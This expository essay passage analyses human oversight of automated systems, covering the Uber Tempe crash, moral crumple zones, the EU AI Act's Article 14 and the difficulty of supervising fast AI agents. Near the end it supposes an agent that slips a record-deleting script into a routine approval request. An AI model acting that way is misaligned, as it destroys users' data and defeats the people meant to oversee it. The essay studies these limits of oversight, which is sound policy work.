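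This evidence does not show that flying with one pilot is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they plan to build, and crews in the simulator performed no worse after interrupted sleep. But the burden of proof is on those who want the change, so the lack of evidence that one pilot is safe is enough to keep the second.

These reasons also differ from accountability, because the pilot left at the controls could still be held responsible for the flight. The second pilot is there largely to monitor the first, and better equipment could one day do that. EASA expects new cockpit technology to be shown to work on two-pilot flights before anyone reconsiders the rule. A separate report for EASA covers the more ambitious idea of a single pilot from take-off to landing, with no second pilot on board who could be woken to help.

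### Oversight as false reassurance

The AI Act requires human oversight without first requiring evidence that the overseers can do the job. This is Green's (2022) main objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies on how governments use algorithms to make or inform decisions. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others ask for "meaningful" human input.

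Green argues that these policies assume abilities that people mostly lack. The evidence on how well people notice failures supports much of his argument, but it doesn't show that human oversight fails in general. For example, people who were better than an AI system at a task improved on its results. This strengthens his case for testing each arrangement, because people help in some cases and make things worse in others, and a policy that simply requires "a human" covers both.

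He also criticizes human oversight for making flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a city wants to buy a program that predicts which parents will neglect their children, and critics show that it is often wrong. The city can reply that a social worker makes the final decision. That reply can overcome the objection even if the social worker usually follows the program and so repeats its errors. When an error harms a family, the city and the vendor can both blame the social worker who signed the form.

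Green accepts a role for human judgement in government, because officials can consider circumstances that no rule anticipated and people can appeal to them. But an official with 200 cases a day and a score on the screen may have no time for either, even if the policy guarantees their discretion.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

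One of her examples is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

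Elish finds a more systematic version of the problem in aviation certification rules, under which an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to regain control, as on flight 447, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the failure can only be the pilot's. Article 14 could have a similar effect. A provider that supplies clear instructions and a stop button may have done everything the law requires, so any remaining failure looks like the overseer's.

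Sometimes the manufacturer takes the blame instead of the operator. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians could learn of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain, and the manufacturer was blamed for faulty software. Elish thinks it mattered that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the cause. If she is right, keeping good records and waiting for the investigation would protect some operators.

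She accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society in the same way. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the people who designed the system or decided how to run it.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A driver employed to supervise the car sat behind the wheel. Elish discussed the case before investigators had finished their work, so their findings are a good test of her idea.

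The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car was doing 45 miles an hour when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, Uber's braking system could not have prevented it, and Uber had designed the car to leave emergency braking to the driver. The driver, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

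These findings suggest that the operator had time to respond. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 200 feet to stop. A person might see a pedestrian at night later than the car's sensors do, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

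The investigators also criticised Uber. The company had turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. It assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and did too little about complacency. The NTSB described the driver's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the collision, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) reports that the NTSB's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not put safety first.

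The legal consequences were less evenly spread. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

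Elish's idea therefore describes how the law divided the consequences better than it describes the driver's control over the car. The driver could have put her phone away, and drivers who faced no penalty might be more tempted to look at theirs. But Uber had made one person's attention the last safeguard, in a job where attention tends to drift. The NTSB's list of causes does not establish how much blame each party deserved, because the agency does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages.

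### Evidence, duties and bans

Green proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

Some of this evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. If an agency plants 200 realistic errors among its cases and officials catch 140 of them, their true detection rate is probably between 63% and 76%. The agency would also have to measure how often officials overrule correct decisions, and repeat the test whenever the system changes. But a demanding standard for algorithms could leave a worse manual process in place, because nobody ever had to prove that it worked.

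Another reply is to give more duties to the organisation that uses the system, because it decides how many people oversee the system, how long they work and what happens when they object. Such duties might include adding safeguards, as Uber did after the crash when it made the Volvo's automatic braking available while the car drove itself. This protected pedestrians even if a driver looked away. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations that use AI agents to train overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them and help them keep their skills. They also want developers to build in pauses at important moments and help users regain their understanding of what the agent is doing.

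The AI Act does less to keep a person in charge than its language on oversight suggests. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers must design or specify oversight measures, but deployers have no clear duty to put complex ones into practice. Deployers must assign competent people with the necessary training and authority, follow the provider's instructions and suspend the system if certain risks appear. Two hospitals could therefore buy the same system and oversee it very differently without either clearly breaking the law.

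For some uses, a ban may be better than human oversight. If a system is often wrong, its errors do serious harm and nobody can detect them in time, adding a person mostly adds someone to blame. The AI Act already prohibits some practices outright. But a ban also loses the system's benefits, so it makes most sense where a reasonable alternative exists.

### Overseeing fast agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents make these problems harder, partly because Article 14 may not apply to them. It covers only high-risk systems, and a system's classification depends largely on its intended use. But people can give a general-purpose agent new tools and kinds of work after it goes on sale.

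Where the article does apply, Gardhouse and colleagues think it assumes a kind of control that is hard to achieve. Overseers are supposed to follow what a system is doing, but agents can work much faster than people and pass work to other agents. If an agent screens 1,000 job applications an hour, a person reviewing every decision has 3.6 seconds for each.

Stopping the agent is only a partial solution. An automatic emergency switch needs a trigger, and designers can't specify triggers for situations they haven't foreseen. Returning to an earlier safe state works only if one exists, as when an employer has a backup of a deleted file. The employer has no such state to return to after 1,000 applicants have read their rejections.

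Gardhouse and colleagues may, however, be reading Article 14 too strictly. The article requires measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, and it lets providers build them into the system. A provider could have the agent hold all rejections for a day, so that a person can examine a sample and look for patterns before anything goes out. This would reduce the speed that made the agent attractive, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent. But a day's delay matters little in hiring, though it would matter much more for an agent that defends a computer network against attacks.

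Responsibility is also harder to trace. One company may train the model, another turn it into an agent, a third supply a tool the agent uses, and a fourth deploy the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". The company that builds the agent has to help overseers understand it, but the Act does not require the model's developer to share enough detail for that. Tool makers largely fall outside the Act's main categories. People harmed by an agent cannot sue under the Act itself, though they may be able to under other EU laws.

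Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report, and that regulators get an ongoing view of how agents behave in use. They also think lawmakers should look to contract law, liability law and financial regulation, which already govern much of what agents do.

Until then, the person who clicked "approve" is the easiest to identify. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users. Suppose an agent asks a developer for permission 50 times in an afternoon, and the 37th request runs a harmless-looking script that deletes customer records. The log will accurately record that the developer approved it. To decide whether the developer deserves the blame, a court or an employer would also have to consider what the request displayed and whether a careful person could have seen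 the danger from it in the time the employer allowed.
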